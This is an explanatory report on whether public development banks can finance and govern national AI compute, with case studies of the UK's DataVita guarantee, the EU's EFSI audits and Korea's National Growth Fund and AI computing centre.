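# Could public development banks govern national AI compute well?

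## What development banks do and what providing AI compute involves

A development bank is a financial institution that a state owns or controls. It lends, guarantees or invests for a public purpose and expects most of its money back. Some countries call it a state investment bank, a promotional bank or an infrastructure bank. The oldest still operating, France's Caisse des Dépôts et Consignations, dates from 1816. In *Capital Markets Usage by Development Banks*, Belin and Menville (2025) counted 522 development banks, which together held $13.9 trillion in assets and accounted for about 7% of the world's annual investment.

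Development banks have usually financed infrastructure, housing, farming, exports and small firms. Governments now also want them to finance AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres, power and networks that support those chips. In August 2026 the National Wealth Fund, the UK's state investor in infrastructure and industry, gave its first support of this kind, a £202 million guarantee for two data centres in Scotland (National Wealth Fund, *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout*, 2026).

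### How a development bank works

Public development banks have no official definition. *Public Development Banks*, a reference book from the French development agency (AFD) and Finance in Common, a worldwide network of such banks, lists five criteria. The bank must be a separate legal entity with its own staff and accounts. Its main product must be finance it expects to get back, so a fund that mostly gives grants does not qualify. It must raise money beyond periodic transfers from the budget. It must have a public policy mandate, meaning the purposes and limits that law or ministers set for it, and government must steer its strategy. State ownership does not determine whether a bank qualifies. France's Postal Bank is state-owned but fails the criteria because it pursues profit as a commercial bank does. The Industrial Development Bank of Türkiye meets them, although all its shareholders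 are private, because the government steers it through funding and support.

Development banks are funded first by equity, which consists of capital from the government and profits the bank keeps. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, for instance, the British finance minister announced another £15.4 billion for the National Wealth Fund. Larger development banks also borrow by selling bonds. Only 139 of the 522 institutions in Belin and Menville's data sell bonds, but those 139 hold 88% of the assets. The median bank holds $3.30 of assets for every $1 of equity; the mean is $7.10, because a few banks borrow very heavily. Borrowing lets a bank finance more with the same public capital, but leaves it less equity per dollar of assets to absorb losses. At the mean ratio, losses of about 14% of assets would wipe out the equity.

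Investors accept a low return on these bonds because a state backs them. German law makes the federal government guarantee everything that KfW, the national development bank, owes. Elsewhere the backing is only implicit, and investors assume that the government would not let its bank fail. Either way, the bank's credit rating usually cannot be higher than the state's. Still, Belin and Menville found that in the vast majority of cases a development bank pays more to borrow than its government does, and German institutions pay some of the widest margins in the euro area.

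The case for a development bank has to rest on staff who can judge and price credit risk, and on a pool of money that outlasts one year's budget and refills as borrowers repay. Cheap money alone is not enough, because a treasury could borrow for less and hand the money out itself.

Raising money through bonds also affects which projects a bank can support. The legal scholar Saule Omarova argues in *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* that a bank that has to pay interest tends to favour projects that earn revenue soon, whatever their public value. Such a bank would probably favour a data centre with a long commercial lease over a cluster of chips that university researchers use for free, because the cluster brings in no money to repay a debt unless somebody else pays for their use of it.

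Development banks mainly make loans, either directly or through commercial banks that choose the final borrowers, as KfW mostly does. Indirect lending requires fewer staff and distances ministers from the choice of borrowers because private banks make the credit decisions, though Omarova warns that the state may lose control of where the money goes. Banks that fund infrastructure tend to lend directly, so a development bank that lends to data centres would probably have to assess each borrower itself.

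With a guarantee, the bank pays nothing at the start. It promises to repay other lenders a stated share of their loss if the borrower fails, and normally charges a fee. In the Scottish deal, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander lent £252.5 million to DataVita, which is building the data centres. The guarantee covers 80% of that sum, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita secures £300m backing for North Lanarkshire data centre projects*, so the three banks risk at most £50.5 million of their own principal. The Scottish National Investment Bank, a second development bank, committed £35 million outside the guarantee. Together, the two public bodies carry up to £237 million of the risk on about £300 million of debt.

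When a development bank invests in equity, it buys a share of a company. The bank gains if the company grows and may get a say in how it is run, but returns vary more than those on loans and the stake takes more work to manage. KfW has a subsidiary that makes equity investments through venture capital funds.

### Other kinds of state investor

Grants from a ministry do not have to be repaid, so unlike loans they can pay for things that will never earn revenue, such as basic research. In the United States, the Department of Energy distributes grants, along with some loans, from funds that Congress approves. Omarova objects that this money depends on unpredictable budget politics and that each department can act only within its own subject area.

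A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's surplus, usually in financial assets abroad. Norway's fund holds about $2.2 trillion from petroleum income and owns almost 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. Most such funds do not borrow, so they face no pressure from bondholders for quick returns. But they are usually meant to preserve and grow national savings, and financing a risky data centre at home fits poorly with that aim.

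A state holding company owns and manages stakes in businesses. Singapore's Temasek began in 1974 with the government's shares in 35 companies and still controls Singapore Airlines. Its portfolio was worth S$434 billion in March 2025. Temasek can act as an owner of the companies it holds, whereas a development bank deals with a borrower through a contract.

The labels "development bank" and "sovereign wealth fund" overlap in practice. Ireland has a sovereign wealth fund meant to support jobs and growth at home, and Temasek sells bonds. Australia calls its National Reconstruction Fund Corporation a "sovereign investor", but it has A$15 billion for loans, equity and guarantees, so it functions as a development bank. The corporation's *National Reconstruction Fund invests in Macquarie Technology Group* reports that it has already backed a cloud and cybersecurity firm. Where such a body's money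 comes from and what it must earn are better guides for judging it than its name.

### What AI compute consists of

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, divides a compute system into hardware, software and infrastructure. The central hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that suits AI because it performs many calculations at once. Software manages the data and lets programs use the chips. Nvidia's GPUs require Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so a government that buys the chips also ties its users to Nvidia's tools. The infrastructure includes servers, cabling and cooling equipment, and all of it needs a large, steady supply of electricity.

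A chip may still work after several years, but by then newer chips do the same calculation faster and with less power, so customers will pay less for time on the old one. A data center's building and grid connection last for decades and can serve several generations of chips. A lender can therefore allow much more time to repay a loan for the building than a loan for the chips.

Two deals from 2026 show the difference. The Scottish loan pays for expanding one data centre and building another, and CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has contracted for the full capacity of both for 15 years. In Korea, the loans will pay for GPUs and other equipment, which a project under the investment firm Brookfield will buy and supply to the operator Naver Cloud (Park, 2026, *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing*). They will cover about 10.7 trillion of the 12.6 trillion won cost,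 or 85%, and the financing relies on long-term revenue from the computing capacity. KB Kookmin, a commercial bank, is arranging the loans.

An operator has to keep the machines running, schedule the work and protect the system from intruders. It usually measures computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours. The users may be AI companies, start-ups, universities or public agencies, and they differ greatly in what they can pay.

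Where public money builds, buys or subsidises compute for chosen groups of users, the result is public compute. Davies and Vipra sort existing schemes into four families:

- general-purpose public supercomputers, such as those of the US Department of Energy;
- public facilities designed for AI, such as the UK's AI Research Resource;
- networks of smaller centres, public or private, such as India's Open Cloud Compute;
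- vouchers or subsidies for time on commercial clouds, which the IndiaAI mission offers.

Vouchers require no construction, but they may subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. Public facilities give the state more control, but it must also choose the hardware and handle the coordination. Most schemes so far serve researchers. A guarantee for a data centre whose whole capacity goes to one commercial cloud company fits none of these categories, because it supports compute without reserving any for a chosen group.

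### Four jobs and five tests

Governing compute provision involves four jobs: financing the compute, owning or operating it, allocating it, and setting conditions on its use. Allocation means deciding which users receive publicly funded computing time, how much they receive, and at what price. In Scotland, different parties do these jobs. Public and private lenders finance the compute, DataVita builds it, and CoreWeave controls the capacity and can resell it.

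Development banks know financing well. They "do not implement projects, they focus on financing them", in the words of AFD and Finance in Common. They also have some practice in setting conditions, mostly environmental and social ones. KfW, for example, has offered cheaper loans and partial debt relief to owners who bring buildings up to higher energy standards. Development banks have little experience allocating computing time. A credit committee judges whether a borrower will repay, which is little help in choosing between a cancer researcher and a start-up that both want the same 50,000 GPU-hours. National laboratories and research institutions have most of the experience in making such choices.

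Think Digital Partners' *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026) describes a public unit that both invests in AI firms and offers them access to state capabilities, including compute. This combination is convenient for young companies, but it also gives the unit a financial reason to favour the firms it has invested in when computing time is scarce.

Five tests can show whether an arrangement works. The first is additionality, meaning what would not have happened without the public finance. The chief executive of the National Wealth Fund, Oliver Holbourn, says in the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* that private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale". That is the guarantor's own account, and the test depends on what the lenders would have offered without the guarantee.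 Pricing can help keep public finance additional. The Business Development Bank of Canada charges risky firms more than commercial banks charge their customers, so a firm that becomes able to borrow elsewhere has a reason to leave.

The next test is whether a bank can resist capture by politicians and by industry. Political capture steers lending towards what benefits politicians, such as votes, patronage or prestige projects. Ministers can legitimately help set a bank's direction. The National Wealth Fund's *Financing the Future*, for example, traces the fund's new mandate to the finance minister's statement of priorities. Problems arise when ministers choose the borrowers. Industry capture steers lending or its terms in favour of borrowers and suppliers, which is a serious risk in AI compute because a few companies sell most of the chips and cloud services.

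Fair allocation requires published criteria and a real chance for applicants without connections or large budgets. It can conflict with sound lending, because the tenant who makes a loan safe may take all the capacity.

Safety conditions are requirements, intended to reduce harm from AI systems, that a firm must meet to receive public finance or computing time. These conditions must be enforceable along the contract chain, which runs from the public lender to the data centre builder, the cloud operator and the final user. A promise by the builder binds the final user only if each party passes it on. Somebody must also be able to detect a breach, and the offender must face a penalty.

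The last test is whether the bank answers to parliament, auditors and the public for the money and for its decisions about who benefits. A reported profit is weak evidence here, because development banks seldom publish their results excluding subsidies. In 2015, for example, Brazil's BNDES reported a profit while receiving a treasury credit subsidy worth an estimated 0.75% of GDP.

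## Testing whether a public lender is needed

A government that wants more AI compute has to ask whether private lenders would finance it anyway. If they would, a public loan or guarantee mostly makes the borrower's debt cheaper and moves some risk from banks to taxpayers. To judge this, the development bank identifies the market failure that keeps private money away, describes what would most likely happen without public finance, and compares that with what it expects to happen if public finance is provided.

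The National Wealth Fund's *Impact Framework* (2026) defines additional impact as the project's total impact minus the most likely outcome if the Fund did not invest. Suppose a developer wants backing for a £300 million data centre, and the bank's staff think it has a 70% chance of going ahead anyway. The expected investment without public finance is 70% of £300 million, or £210 million. The bank will probably publicise the full £300 million, but the expected additional investment is £90 million.

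Without the bank, a project might also go ahead at a smaller size. If staff estimate a 50% chance of the full £300 million project, a 30% chance of one half as big and a 20% chance of no project, the expected investment without the bank is £195 million, and the bank's involvement would add an expected £105 million.

The estimate of extra investment depends heavily on the probability that the project would have gone ahead anyway, which nobody can observe. In the simple version, a 90% probability cuts the extra investment to £30 million, and a 40% probability raises it to £180 million. A bank should therefore write down its estimate of the probability and its reasons before it signs, when it has no deal to defend. Even a good estimate can overstate the gain to the country, because the project may use electricians, grid connections or chips that another domestic project would have used.

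A public bank's staff can look for evidence of what would happen without its finance. The National Wealth Fund's *Additionality of UKIB investments* lists evidence that its predecessor, the UK Infrastructure Bank (UKIB), accepted, including written details of the project's fundraising, discussions with other lenders, and board papers comparing the expected return with the company's minimum return, with and without the bank's finance. The discussions with other lenders are probably the most useful, because the borrower writes the board papers and wants the money.

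The Fund defines additionality broadly. A deal can count as additional if the finance makes a project happen sooner or at a larger size, or if private lenders would not offer suitable terms. Conditions that raise the benefit to the UK can also count, as long as the Fund has evidence of a shortage of finance across the sector. Where evidence about a project is hard to get, staff may rely heavily on their knowledge of the market. These are all real forms of additionality, but a borrower who could already find the money elsewhere may still qualify, because public finance is often cheaper or longer-term.

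Some critics think even this test is too strict. The New Economics Foundation's *Firing up the fund* (2025) argues that UKIB was too narrow and passive, and that the Fund should focus less on proving additionality deal by deal and more on how its investments together serve national economic goals. This argument has some merit, since building a new industry may take several deals that look unnecessary on their own. But the Fund has limited money. Parliament's Treasury Committee warned that the Fund's size would hold it back, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Wealth Fund Unlikely to ‘Shift Dial’ on Growth, MPs Warn* (2025). Lending in place of a willing private lender leaves the Fund with less money for projects that have no such lender.

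### The case for public lending

Lenders judge a loan partly by how similar loans have turned out. A new kind of asset has no such history, so lenders stay away and the history never builds up. *Breaking the Catch-22* (Betermier, 2025), a study for Canada's C.D. Howe Institute, gives the example of a new charging network for electric cars, which may have few customers for years and no earlier network for lenders to compare it with. A public bank can make the first loans and let others learn from the results. A private bank has less reason to go first, because it would bear the early losses and its competitors would learn from them for free.

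Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation did something like this for farmers who plant trees to earn carbon credits. Commercial banks had no settled way to assess loans to these farmers, so in 2025 the corporation put A$200 million into cheaper loans through Rabobank Australia and helped write a guide to managing the credits.

Betermier uses four categories of market failure, which he takes from the economists Mazzucato and Penna. Each has a possible counterpart in AI compute:

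- **Venture:** investors avoid an asset because it is too new or complex. A loan secured on GPUs could fit, because nobody can be sure what a five-year-old AI chip will be worth.
- **Countercyclical:** private money floods in during booms and dries up in slumps. In 2026, with AI investment booming, this is a reason for a public bank to hold money back.
- **Development:** newcomers cannot break into a market that a few giants dominate. A small cloud company competing with Amazon and Microsoft may face this problem.
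- **Challenge-led:** the government wants something that investors have little reason to value, such as computing time for university research.

The challenge-led case is the strongest for compute, because it does not depend on lenders misjudging anything. A university team might use a cluster to develop a better test for a crop disease, and thousands of farms would benefit without paying the data centre. The data centre's owner cannot charge for that benefit, so private investors will build too little capacity for such work however much money they have. A loan alone does not solve this, because somebody still has to pay for the researchers' time on the machines.

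The government's ability to borrow cheaply is a weaker argument for a public lender. Betermier cites work by Boyer, Gravel and Mokbel, who point out that taxpayers in effect promise to put in more money if a project fails. The interest rate on government debt doesn't include the cost of that promise.

Betermier's own evidence is 20 interviews, mostly with executives of infrastructure banks. The interviews show how these banks believe they help, but they cannot show how many projects needed the banks, and Betermier leaves the quantitative analysis of the banks' results to later work. He also warns that a public bank can crowd out private lenders by offering terms that they cannot match. The Canada Infrastructure Bank tries to avoid this by leaving a market once private lenders are established there.

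### The case against: private money is already there

Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion, though some of it pays for things other than AI.

Public funds have far less to spend than the four companies. In a June 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *National Wealth Fund* (2026), a Treasury minister put the Fund's capital at £27.8 billion, of which it had invested £5.8 billion since 2024. The October Budget's £15.4 billion brings the capital to about £43 billion, or $56 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Amazon plans to spend nearly four times that in 2026 alone, while the Fund has to spread its money over several years and many industries.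 At the same exchange rate, the Fund's £202 million guarantee for the Scottish data centres equals about three hours of the four companies' planned spending.

Outside lenders are joining in too. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR on financing vehicles worth more than $500 billion (Stan, 2026, *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says none of the six turned him down (Khan, 2026, *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class*).

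The Korean chip financing that KB Kookmin Bank is arranging challenges the argument from untested assets more directly. It is Korea's first GPU financing, and project lenders there had mostly financed property and power plants. It is also the country's largest ever syndicated loan arrangement, in which several institutions share the lending. Hana Bank, Shinhan Bank, Woori Bank and NH Investment & Securities are reportedly taking part, and Park mentions no state guarantee. The loans total about $8 billion, roughly twenty times the Scottish facility, and pay for chips, which lose value much faster than buildings.

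So commercial banks will sometimes lend against a new kind of asset before a public bank does. But the Korean project had advantages that others may lack. Brookfield is one of the world's largest asset managers, the customer belongs to one of Korea's biggest internet companies, and about 1.9 trillion won of the 12.6 trillion won cost will come from sources other than loans. Korea also has a public National Growth Fund for strategic industries, so its banks do not work in a purely private market.

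Some borrowers may also be unable to get loans even when money is abundant worldwide. The technology giants mostly build for themselves and their own customers. Stan reports that Saudi Arabia's planned data centres need more debt than the country's banks can supply, and that Nvidia's financing vehicles keep borrowers within its own ecosystem. A start-up that wants to use a competitor's chips may get no help from those vehicles. In some places the main obstacle is planning permission, which a loan cannot secure. The number of local bans on data centres in the United States passed 500 in July 2026.

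The case for a public lender is weak when a large developer has already signed a strong customer, but stronger when the users are researchers or small companies, or when domestic banks are too small to finance the project.

### What auditors found

Development banks usually judge their own additionality. The best independent check is the European Court of Auditors' *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019). The fund (EFSI) combined a €16 billion guarantee from the EU budget with €5 billion from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's development bank. It aimed to let the EIB take more risk and to generate €315 billion of investment by July 2018.

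The auditors surveyed organisations that had received EFSI finance for infrastructure and innovation. Of the 86 that replied, 59 said that without it they could not have carried out their project at all, or not to the same extent or in the same time. The other 27, or 31%, said they could have financed the whole project from other sources. Of those 27, 88% cited lower cost as a reason for choosing EFSI, and 52% the longer time to repay. Recipients have some reason to say they needed the money, so the true share that did not need it is probably higher than 31%.

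EFSI's rules made this problem more likely. A deal counted as additional if it fell into the EIB's category of "special activities", which covers loans with an expected loss above 2% and all equity investments, so assessors did not always have to ask whether the project could get money elsewhere.

In one case, the EIB made a 20-year loan to a gas network company and justified it partly by the risk of lending for so long. The company had recently sold €0.9 billion of bonds and had a credit line from commercial banks. Its representatives told the auditors that it could have raised the money elsewhere, but that the EIB offered better terms. In another case, the EIB's board had already approved an ordinary loan to an energy company. The EIB then replaced it with a riskier type of bond for the same amount, which qualified for the EU guarantee. This let the EIB test a new product, but the project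 had not needed EFSI.

The auditors also looked at how the EIB counted the investment that EFSI "mobilised". For one infrastructure project, the EIB cut its planned loan from about 29% of the eligible cost to about 9%, and existing investors covered around 80%. The EIB still counted the full cost as mobilised and reported about €53 of investment for each euro of EFSI support.

The auditors returned to the programme in *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) and estimated that its reported total of €503 billion in investment was €131 billion too high. The largest error, €77.4 billion, was expected investment counted before the EFSI money meant to produce it had reached any final recipient. Another €46.1 billion belonged to other EU programmes.

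Correcting those errors leaves €372 billion, but that figure still includes investment that would have happened anyway. In the auditors' example, a project that would have gone ahead at €10,000 without a guarantee goes ahead at €15,000 with one. The guarantee added €5,000, but the EIB's method counts all €15,000. Nobody studied what EFSI caused. The European Commission said that it lacked suitable data and that a full study would have to cover years after the programme ended. The Council of the European Union accepted that such estimates are costly but said that more could be done to assess additionality afterwards.

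The auditors still judged that EFSI contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap, and 53% of the lenders they questioned in 2025 said it let them finance projects they would otherwise have had to refuse. A bank considering a data centre can use the 31% as a starting estimate of the chance that the project does not need public money. Because so much private capital is now available for AI projects, that chance is probably higher for a data centre with a signed tenant.

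### Testing the DataVita guarantee

The National Wealth Fund justifies its guarantee to DataVita's lenders partly by the shortage of private finance that its chief executive describes. Its other reasons are that it expects the two data centres to be the first step towards a bigger campus, to create around 600 construction jobs and about 100 permanent ones, and to strengthen the UK's "sovereign AI capability".

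The most plausible market failure concerns the tenant. DataVita will repay its lenders from the rent on the 15-year lease, and its only tenant there, CoreWeave, started in 2017. If CoreWeave fails in year six, DataVita will need another tenant for two specialised buildings. AIwire's *Nvidia Secures $6.3B CoreWeave Deal, Commits to Major UK AI Rollout* (2025) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unused computing capacity under a $6.3 billion deal. But Nvidia made that commitment to CoreWeave, and it does not guarantee the rent to DataVita's banks.

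High risk alone is not a market failure. If the banks wanted a higher interest rate because CoreWeave might really fail, they were pricing the loan correctly, and the guarantee moves most of that risk to the public. The Fund's case is stronger if the banks overestimated the risk because they had seen few leases like this one, or if the project brings wider benefits that DataVita cannot charge for.

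The project's history suggests that much of it would have gone ahead without the guarantee. DataVita filed plans for both buildings in 2025, according to Baxtel's *DataVita Secures £300m Debt Facility for North Lanarkshire Data Center Expansion*. That September, eleven months before the guarantee, CoreWeave (2025) announced a £1.5 billion investment in the UK that included a partnership with DataVita. When the Fund announced its support, DataVita's managing director said that work was "well advanced on site", that the company had contracts for every megawatt and that the first building would be finished in 2026.

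This evidence is limited because a developer may start building in the expectation of a guarantee, and announcements of private investment often exceed the money committed. In January 2026 the government said £8.2 billion of private investment backed the wider development, according to WiredGov's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026). Six months later a Guardian investigation concluded that the developers had misrepresented their plans for powering the site, as reported in Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). The £8.2 billion is therefore poor evidence that private lenders were ready to finance these two buildings.

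The evidence from the lenders' behaviour is mixed. Siemens Financial Services, a private lender, lent without a guarantee, but its share was probably only about £12 million. The Scottish National Investment Bank also lent without one, and one of its investment directors called the deal "a strong commercial proposition". These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that private finance was difficult to find, though both lenders may have joined only because the guarantee had secured the rest of the money.

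Other public support makes it even harder to tell what the guarantee achieved. From April 2027, the site could save up to £24 on each megawatt-hour it takes from the grid, according to CMS's *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*. At that rate, every 10 megawatts in constant use would save about £2.1 million a year. The guarantee added less if this discount already made the data centres profitable enough for lenders.

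The extra investment depends on which alternative the guarantee replaced. These figures are illustrative and treat the project as costing £300 million, split equally between the two buildings:

| Without the guarantee | Extra investment in the UK | What the guarantee changed |
|---|---|---|
| Banks lend the same amount at a higher rate | None | DataVita pays less interest |
| DataVita builds both data centres a year later | None in the long run | Capacity arrives a year sooner |
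| DataVita builds only one | £150 million | The second data centre |
| CoreWeave rents elsewhere in the UK | None | The jobs go to Lanarkshire |
| Nobody builds either | £300 million | Both data centres |

The public evidence fits the first two rows best. The guarantee probably made the debt cheaper or sped up the work, and it may have secured the second building. Little evidence suggests that both data centres would have failed without it. The Fund could strengthen its case by showing which banks refused to lend without the guarantee, or what rate they wanted. It could include this evidence in the factsheet that its policy is to publish on every deal, which summarises its additionality assessment.

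### What "sovereign" capability did the UK gain?

"Sovereign" compute can mean machines located in the UK, machines that a British company controls, or machines that British users have a right to use. The guarantee helps with the first. Machines in the UK are subject to British law, and in an emergency the government might be able to pass a law controlling their use.

DataVita, a British company, will run the buildings, but CoreWeave, an American one, plans to install the Nvidia chips and can sell the computing time to anyone it chooses. DataVita's other customers include central government, local authorities and universities, but the lease gives them no claim on these two data centres. British researchers can buy time from CoreWeave at its usual prices, as they could if the chips were in another country.

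The Fund's own framework counts conditions that increase the benefit to the UK as a form of additionality, so the Fund could have asked, for instance, for a share of the GPU-hours for British universities. This would have given the public something that the lease to CoreWeave did not, even if private banks would have paid for the buildings anyway. None of the public announcements from the Fund, the Scottish National Investment Bank or the UK government mentions such a condition. The government's announcement does mention a community fund of up to £543 million for local training and charities, but ministers had already announced that in January, seven months before the guarantee.

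## Choosing the institution and dividing its powers

A development bank that guarantees a data centre could ask for a share of its GPU-hours, but someone would still have to choose which researchers and start-ups get them. No institution is good at all four jobs of financing compute, operating it, allocating it and setting conditions on its use. A government therefore has to decide which body does each job and what each body can refuse.

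### Six kinds of institution

A ministry programme buys compute with money from the government budget. Korea's science ministry put about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) into 13,000 GPUs in 2025, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. The ministry spent a month choosing three companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to run them. A ministry can serve users who will never pay, but it has to ask for more money when the chips age, and ministers are closely involved in every decision about who benefits.

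A development bank is best at financing and worst at choosing users. Its need for repayment leads it to favour companies that are already strong.

A sovereign wealth fund can wait decades for a return, but it usually holds small stakes, and a shareholder with 1.5% cannot tell a data centre operator which customers to serve. If the fund bought a controlling stake in a domestic operator, it would be acting as a state holding company.

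State holding companies are better at ownership. One that controlled a compute operator could replace bad managers and block the operator's sale to foreign buyers. Its weakness is in allocating compute, because its own profit falls whenever the operator sells computing hours cheaply to a university.

A joint public body pools money from several governments. In July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which co-funds Europe's supercomputers, opened a call for very large AI data centres that it calls gigafactories. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that EuroHPC wants up to seven, spread across at least seven member states. A joint body can judge every applicant by the same criteria, and no single minister controls it. But each government expects something for its contribution, and if seven sites are spread across seven countries, no country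 can have two, even if it has the two best sites.

The last option is a project company, which has its own shareholders and debts and which investors set up for a single project. It brings in firms that know how to run data centres, and each shareholder normally risks only its own stake. But those firms want revenue, and a government with a minority of the shares cannot order the company to serve people who pay less.

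| Institution | Jobs it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry programme | Allocating; setting conditions | Depends on each year's budget; ministers are close to the choices |
| Development bank | Financing; some conditions | Choosing users; favours strong borrowers |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Long-term equity | Small stakes give little control |
| State holding company | Owning and operating | Loses profit on cheap public access |
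| Joint public body | Financing and allocating across borders | Slow; shares out sites between members |
| Project company | Operating; attracting private money | Puts paying customers first |

Governments usually combine these. Korea uses a development bank, a ministry and a project company at once.

### Korea's National Growth Fund

Korea comes closest to running national compute through a development bank. Its National Growth Fund, which some English reports call the Public Growth Fund, started in December 2025 with 150 trillion won (about $113 billion) to invest in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries over five years.

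The fund grew out of a low-interest loan programme that the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB) launched in 2024 to lend semiconductor companies 17 trillion won over three years. Kim Ki-tae, an official who worked on that programme and then on the fund, explains the choice of loans in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund*. Some people wanted subsidies, but the budget could not cover large ones, and low-interest loans cut companies' costs for relatively little public spending.

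Kim was also unhappy with the government's earlier investment funds. Their private managers looked for safe returns and split the money into investments of about 5 to 6 billion won each (roughly $4 million), too little to build a large data centre. The new fund therefore also invests directly. This gives the state more control over where the money goes, but it means private managers no longer stand between ministers and the companies receiving that money.

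Korea's National Growth Fund gets half its money from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). The commission, Korea's financial regulator, oversees the fund and plans to use 15 trillion won to buy shares directly, 35 trillion to invest through other funds, 50 trillion for infrastructure and 50 trillion for low-interest loans.

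Under the plan in the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), KDB manages the bond-financed half of the fund and contributes enough to cover the interest on the bonds. To attract private investors, another 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget takes the first losses. If that money covered the first losses on a pool of 10 trillion won and the pool lost 8%, the budget would lose 800 billion won and the other investors would lose nothing.

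The regulator also cut the risk weight on banks' investments in qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%. The risk weight determines how much of its own capital a bank must hold against an investment. At the international minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank investing 100 billion won would need 8 billion won of capital instead of 32 billion. This makes the investments cheaper for the bank but no safer.

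The power to decide is spread widely:

- The government selects "megaprojects" for the fund to support, and a ministerial meeting under the deputy prime minister coordinates policy.
- A strategy committee of public and private experts advises on direction but has no say over individual investments.
- An investment deliberation committee and a fund management deliberation committee decide on the investments, in two tiers.
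- A secretariat at KDB does the administrative work, and a team at the regulator includes officials from ten ministries.

The Asia Business Daily's *2026 Management Plan Announced* (2025) reports that the government appoints the members of the fund management committee. So the government picks both the large projects and people who approve them. KDB has more influence over direct investments, because it and the big financial groups find most of the companies. The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, complained in *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) that they look too much at a company's finances and too little at its technology. Its remedy was a new body of ministries, venture capital firms and private equity firms to look for other companies.

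Members of parliament had the opposite worry, that the fund gave out money too easily. At an audit in October 2026, they objected that the fund management committee had approved all 30 proposals it received, and alleged that some committee members had direct interests in companies that received money (박 (2026), *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란*, in Korean). The regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, answered that the fund has a review procedure and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

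The committee approved all 30 projects, but they may still have been checked before reaching it. By the launch, the government had more than 100 requests worth about 153 trillion won, five times what it planned to spend in 2026, so somebody must have been rejecting or delaying projects. If officials and secretariat staff do this before the committee meets, outsiders cannot see which projects lost out or why. A committee that published its refusals, or at least their number, would be easier to trust.

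Pressure to spend probably makes it harder to refuse funding. The government set a target of 30 trillion won for 2026 and said it would exceed it if demand allowed. AI firms had received over 8 trillion won by November, and The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) puts the plan for 2027 at more than 10 trillion. The government is also raising the fund's total to 200 trillion won.

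### The computing centre that nobody wanted to build

Korea's science ministry had a separate plan for public compute, a National AI Computing Center costing up to 2.5 trillion won. A project company would own it, with the state holding 51% and private firms 49%. Kakao, Naver and Korea's three mobile carriers all came to the briefing, but none of them bid, The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* reported in May 2025. The ministry repeated the call in June on the same terms and again received no bids, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*.

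Companies most disliked a put option that would require the private shareholders to buy the state's shares, with interest, if the project company closed down. The state would share in the gains if the company did well, but would be repaid like a lender if it failed. Suppose the state had invested 200 billion won, the most it planned to, and the company failed after five years. At 3% interest, the private shareholders would owe about 232 billion won for worthless shares, on top of losing their own investment.

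The firms had other reasons to stay away. The government's 51% stake would let it outvote them, and it might classify the company as a public institution (Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*). Half the centre's AI chips had to be Korean by 2030. Nobody knew how much computing time customers would buy. Some companies may also have been waiting until after the June 2025 presidential election.

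The ministry opened a third call in September 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* sets out the changes:

| Term | First two calls | Third call |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of the company | 51% | Below 30% |
| Put option | Private firms buy out the state, with interest | None |
| Korean AI chips | 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
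| Investment tax credit | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The company could also set its services and prices freely, and the ministry promised to steer publicly funded AI projects towards the centre. This time one consortium applied, led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Because the ministry made all the changes at once, nobody can tell which concession brought Samsung in. The most likely one is the removal of the put option, which could have cost a shareholder more than it invested. The ministry might have kept a larger stake if it had dropped that clause first and tried again.

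The ministry was in a weaker position because Samsung's consortium was the only bidder. The evaluation gave credit for helping small firms and universities, but there was no competing bid that might have promised them more.

The parties signed their agreements in May 2026. Private shareholders put in 284 billion won and public shareholders 116 billion, giving the public a 29% stake (The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*). Of the public money, 80 billion won came from the budget through KDB, 18 billion from the bond-financed half of the National Growth Fund, and 18 billion from an infrastructure fund of the Industrial Bank of Korea, another state bank (Digital Today). The company plans to borrow at least 2 trillion won more.

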